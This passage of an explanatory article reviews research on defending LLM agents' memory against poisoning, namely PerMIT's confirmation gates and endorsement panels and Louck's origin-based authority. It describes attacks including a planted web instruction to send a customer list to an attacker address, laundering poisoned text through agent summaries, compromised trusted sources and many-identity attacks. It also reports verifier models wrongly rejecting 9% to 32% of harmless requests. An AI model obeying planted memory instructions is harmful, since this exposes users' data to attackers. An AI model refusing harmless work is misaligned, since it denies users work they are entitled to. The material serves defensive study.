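Even when the gate accepted everything, only about four of 80 attacks succeeded. The verifiers therefore had very few attacks to stop, so their perfect scores are weak evidence of how well they recognise poison. In some cases the reader may already have returned clean text or refused to cooperate. Jiang and colleagues did not search for attacks designed to fool these particular verifiers, and they leave that as an open question.

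The verifiers also blocked legitimate work. The agents' own models rejected between 9% and 14% of harmless requests, and two small Qwen models rejected between 8% and 32%. Kimi K2.5's average score fell the most, from 91 with a perfect verifier to 71 with the 4B model.

### Pooling confirmations

In a large organisation, many people would have to confirm the same useful entry. PerMIT's shared tier lets later users rely on earlier confirmations. An entry's owner must first approve its publication. Other users can then find it, but each must confirm it at their own gate before using it. Each acceptance also counts as a signed endorsement of that exact text for that tool. Changing even one character creates a new entry with no endorsements.

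Once an entry has N endorsements for a tool, and a waiting period has passed without a rejection, PerMIT promotes it to "community-confirmed". Other users can then use it with that tool without a gate, unless their copy arrives through a handle. Each identity counts once per text. The endorsers must come from a minimum number of separate pools, such as different organisations, and no pool can supply more than its share of the endorsements.

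One rejection from a user in good standing freezes an entry's promotion. The next *k* eligible users who want the entry and have not judged that text before then form a panel, and their decisions at their own gates count as votes. In the main tests, *k* was 31. Twenty acceptances clear the entry and 12 rejections remove it, so 31 votes always decide the outcome. A cleared entry still needs its N endorsements, and the panel's acceptances count towards them.

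A hostile user can also freeze a good entry by disputing it, although users can still confirm a frozen entry for themselves. PerMIT limits each identity to one such dispute per text in a given period, and suspends users' dispute rights if panels keep overturning their rejections. If honest panel members accept good entries 90% of the time and one member is hostile, a panel wrongly removes a good entry in about one case in 11,000.

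Nobody else can delete an entry that a user has personally confirmed. This protects users against malicious deletion, but it also means that users who accepted a poisoned entry keep their copies after it is removed from the shared tier. They receive a notification but have to delete the copies themselves.

### The chance of promoting a poisoned entry

A poisoned entry can be promoted in two ways: nobody rejects it, or somebody does and a panel clears it. Suppose an attacker controls *f* identities, of which *f_s* can sit on panels. Let *m* be the number of acceptances that clears an entry, and let *q* be the minimum probability that an honest reviewer catches the poison. For each attempt at promotion,

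P(promotion) ≤ (1 − q)^(N − f) + Σ C(k − f_s, h) (1 − q)^h q^(k − f_s − h)

where the sum runs over *h*, the number of honest panel members who accept, from m − f_s to k − f_s. The first term is the probability that all the honest endorsers the attacker needs miss the poison. The second is the probability that enough honest panel members miss it.

With N = 10, f = 2, k = 31, m = 20, f_s = 1 and q = 0.6, eight honest endorsers must all miss the poison, which has a probability of 0.4⁸, or 0.066%. The chance that at least 19 of 30 honest panel members miss it is 0.83%. The total is about 0.896%. The result changes sharply with the catch rate:

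| Catch rate, q | Without a dispute | Through a panel | Upper limit on promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7% | 43.1% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| 60% | 0.07% | 0.83% | 0.90% |
| 70% | 0.007% | 0.016% | 0.023% |

Requiring more endorsements reduces only the first term. In an example where endorsers catch 40% of poison and panel members catch 60%, Jiang and colleagues report that raising N from 3 to 14 cuts the upper limit by a factor of 58. The limit falls from about 61% to just over 1%, and no further increase in N could bring it below 0.83%.

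The formula requires each honest reviewer to have at least probability *q* of catching the poison, whatever has happened before, including when every earlier reviewer has missed it. Reviewers' mistakes don't have to be independent. The attacker can choose whom to approach first, so *q* must hold for the most easily fooled group.

An average catch rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose one poisoned entry in ten fools everybody, and each reviewer independently catches two thirds of the others. The average catch rate is 60%, but *q* is zero for the entries that fool everybody, so the formula gives no protection against them. About 10% of poisoned entries could be promoted, more than ten times the 0.896% limit.

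The limit also applies only to a single attempt. An attacker can reword a poisoned entry, and because PerMIT compares exact text, people who endorsed one version can endorse the next. If each of 100 versions independently had a 0.896% chance of being promoted, the chance that at least one would be promoted is about 59%. PerMIT slows this by limiting how many entries each identity can submit in a given period.

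### Five billion attempts and 90 agents

Jiang and colleagues simulated five billion promotion attempts. They tried nine attack strategies, including showing an entry to fewer people once someone had rejected it and having the attacker dispute its own entry. None did better than the formula allows. This is good evidence that the protocol's rules match the mathematics, but the simulated reviewers had preset catch rates, so the simulation doesn't show that real people or models would catch 60% of poison.

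A smaller simulation had 120 users who shared 122 entries, two of them poisoned. Pooling confirmations reduced the approvals required from each user by an average of 2.36, or 38%.

The most realistic test used language models on the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark also used in the EDV tests. Groups of 12, 24, 60 or 90 agents tried tasks, wrote down what they had learned and reviewed one another's entries. No people took part, and all the agents in a group ran on the same model. New agents with no other memory then used the community-confirmed entries on 24 tasks the group had not seen, attempting each task twice. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for groups of 90.

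| Model | No shared entries | Entries promoted by PerMIT | Unfiltered entries | Number of entries, PerMIT and unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.799 | 0.882 | 48 and 71 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.792 | 0.885 | 0.896 | 64 and 66 |
| GLM-5 | 0.958 | 0.969 | 1.000 | 45 and 70 |

Averaged over the four group sizes, shared memory improved scores by 0.136 for Sonnet and 0.112 for Kimi, both statistically significant. GLM-5 had little room to improve. Every model averaged higher with the unfiltered entries, so the endorsement process may have held back useful knowledge. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether those differences could be due to chance. On banking tasks, shared memory made no detectable difference, probably because the agents could already look up what they needed.

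Each agent did about the same amount of checking as the groups grew. Sonnet agents averaged 13.9 reviews each in the group of 24 and 14.3 in the group of 90, while promoted entries rose from seven to 48. The smallest groups could not make full use of the panels because 12 agents can freeze an entry but not supply the 20 acceptances needed to clear it.

Jiang and colleagues also submitted 12 entries containing direct malicious instructions, and none reached community-confirmed status. With only 12 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 22%. Direct instructions are also easier to recognise than plausible false facts, and the test did not measure whether individual agents accepted the entries before promotion.

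### Tying authority to where an entry came from

PerMIT keeps untrusted text away from the agent until someone confirms it. The less restrictive approach in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) lets the agent read untrusted text and use it in an answer, but that text alone can't cause a consequential action such as a payment.

A monitor labels each entry by the channel it came through. Input from the user or an approved tool can support actions. The agent's own notes can inform its answers. Outside content and whatever is derived from it can't authorise anything.

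The last rule is meant to stop what Louck calls laundering. Suppose a web page tells the agent to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent summarises the page in its own words, and the summary looks like an ordinary note, so a filter that reads only the note may accept it. The monitor still treats it as outside content. The same rule applies if a trusted tool repeats an attacker's text. Copying a planted claim also doesn't give it more authority.

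An outside value can still support an action if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it. The sources must have separate administrators and must not get their data from the same place. For example, the bank and a separate company register might both have to confirm customer 118's new bank account before a refund is sent to it. Without that confirmation, the user can still approve the payment. This approval works once and only for a specific tool, value and amount, whereas in PerMIT approving one refund to an account could also authorise a later one.

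Louck compared this system with reimplemented versions of other kinds of defence on eight models. The figures are percentages of attacks that succeeded:

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 |
| Judging the content | 0 | 68 |
| Following links between entries | 0 | 47 |
| Authority tied to origin | 0 | 0 |

All of them allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources supported. The zeros for the origin-based system follow largely from its rules, because the monitor had correct labels and blocked any payment or other consequential action that relied on an unconfirmed outside value. A more revealing test let the attacker take over some of the trusted sources. No attacks succeeded with one compromised source, but 67% succeeded with two independent ones. When the two sources shared an administrator or supplier, 67% of attacks succeeded if the monitor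 only counted sources, and none did if it checked for the connection. Requiring three sources also stopped an attacker who controlled only two.

The formal evidence is narrower than PerMIT's. A program checked all 3,270 reachable states of a model with three memory slots and up to two sessions. Louck extends the result to larger systems with an argument that is partly machine-checked and partly worked out by hand.

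The system also allows poisoned text to distort answers that don't trigger an action, and Louck leaves memory shared between agents out of scope. This is a serious omission for a group of agents, because another agent might treat the distorted answer as fact. PerMIT covers both cases but requires confirmation more often.

### Who is at the gate?

Both systems depend on somebody making good decisions, but neither Jiang and colleagues nor Louck ran tests with real people. In the PerMIT tests, three models each made 98 to 125 confirmation requests over 120 harmless checks, or about one per check. If a person received 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 was poisoned, they would see a poisoned request about once every ten days, and approving everything would be tempting.

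Batches make careful review harder still. PerMIT can display many values and ask for a single decision on all of them, so a person who spots one bad value has to reject the whole batch. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that displaying every value doesn't ensure that anyone reads them all, and they recommend small batches.

If a user carelessly lets the agent read even one poisoned note, the agent may follow the note's instructions when using tools that PerMIT doesn't classify as sensitive. For example, the note might lead the agent to take private information the user has typed and put it in a web search that the attacker can monitor. By default, PerMIT allows the agent to write such a search without a gate, but an optional setting adds a check.

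A language-model verifier may approve whatever sounds confident, as agents did in the debates described earlier. The gate shows where a value came from, but part of that description may be the source's unverified claim about itself. A verifier that runs on the same model as the agent may also accept the same false claim. Jiang and colleagues recommend reviewers from different models and users, although models from different developers can still make the same mistakes.

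A panel can also err because its members use an entry for different purposes. Suppose an entry gives a false bank account for a supplier. Someone preparing a payment rejects it, but most of the panel want it only for a contact list, where the mistake does no immediate harm, so they may honestly vote to clear it. Their mistake removes the freeze but doesn't directly promote the entry for payments, which still requires ten endorsements from people using the payment tool.

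### One adversary with many names

The promotion formula depends on a known limit on how many identities an attacker can hold. In the worked example the attacker had two, one of them eligible for panels. With five, all eligible, the upper limit on promotion rises from 0.9% to 6.2%. With ten identities split evenly between two pools, the attacker could supply all ten endorsements and might get an entry promoted before any honest user had seen it.

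Endorsements last, so an attacker could use one account this month and another next month. The limit therefore has to cover every identity the attacker ever controls. A company that issues all its agents' identities could enforce such a limit, as long as nobody breaks into the system that issues them. Jiang and colleagues accept that the guarantees for the shared tier don't hold where new identities are free and unlimited, as they can be in a public registry. The protection for a single user still holds there because it doesn't depend on other identities.

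### Ten endorsements for an old address

Even honest and careful reviewers can leave a false entry in place. Suppose ten agents correctly endorse "Customer 118 lives in Leeds" for the delivery tool, and PerMIT promotes it. The customer then moves to Bristol. The endorsements are tied to the exact text, so they remain valid, while the new entry about Bristol starts with none. The promotion rule doesn't compare the two entries, so the outdated one stays promoted.

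An agent that knows about the move can reject the Leeds entry, which suspends it until a panel decides. But the panel members may never have seen the customer's email, and the old address will look as plausible as it did when the first ten agents approved it. If the panel clears the entry, agents can again send parcels to Leeds without confirming the address first, while each new user of the Bristol entry still has to confirm it.
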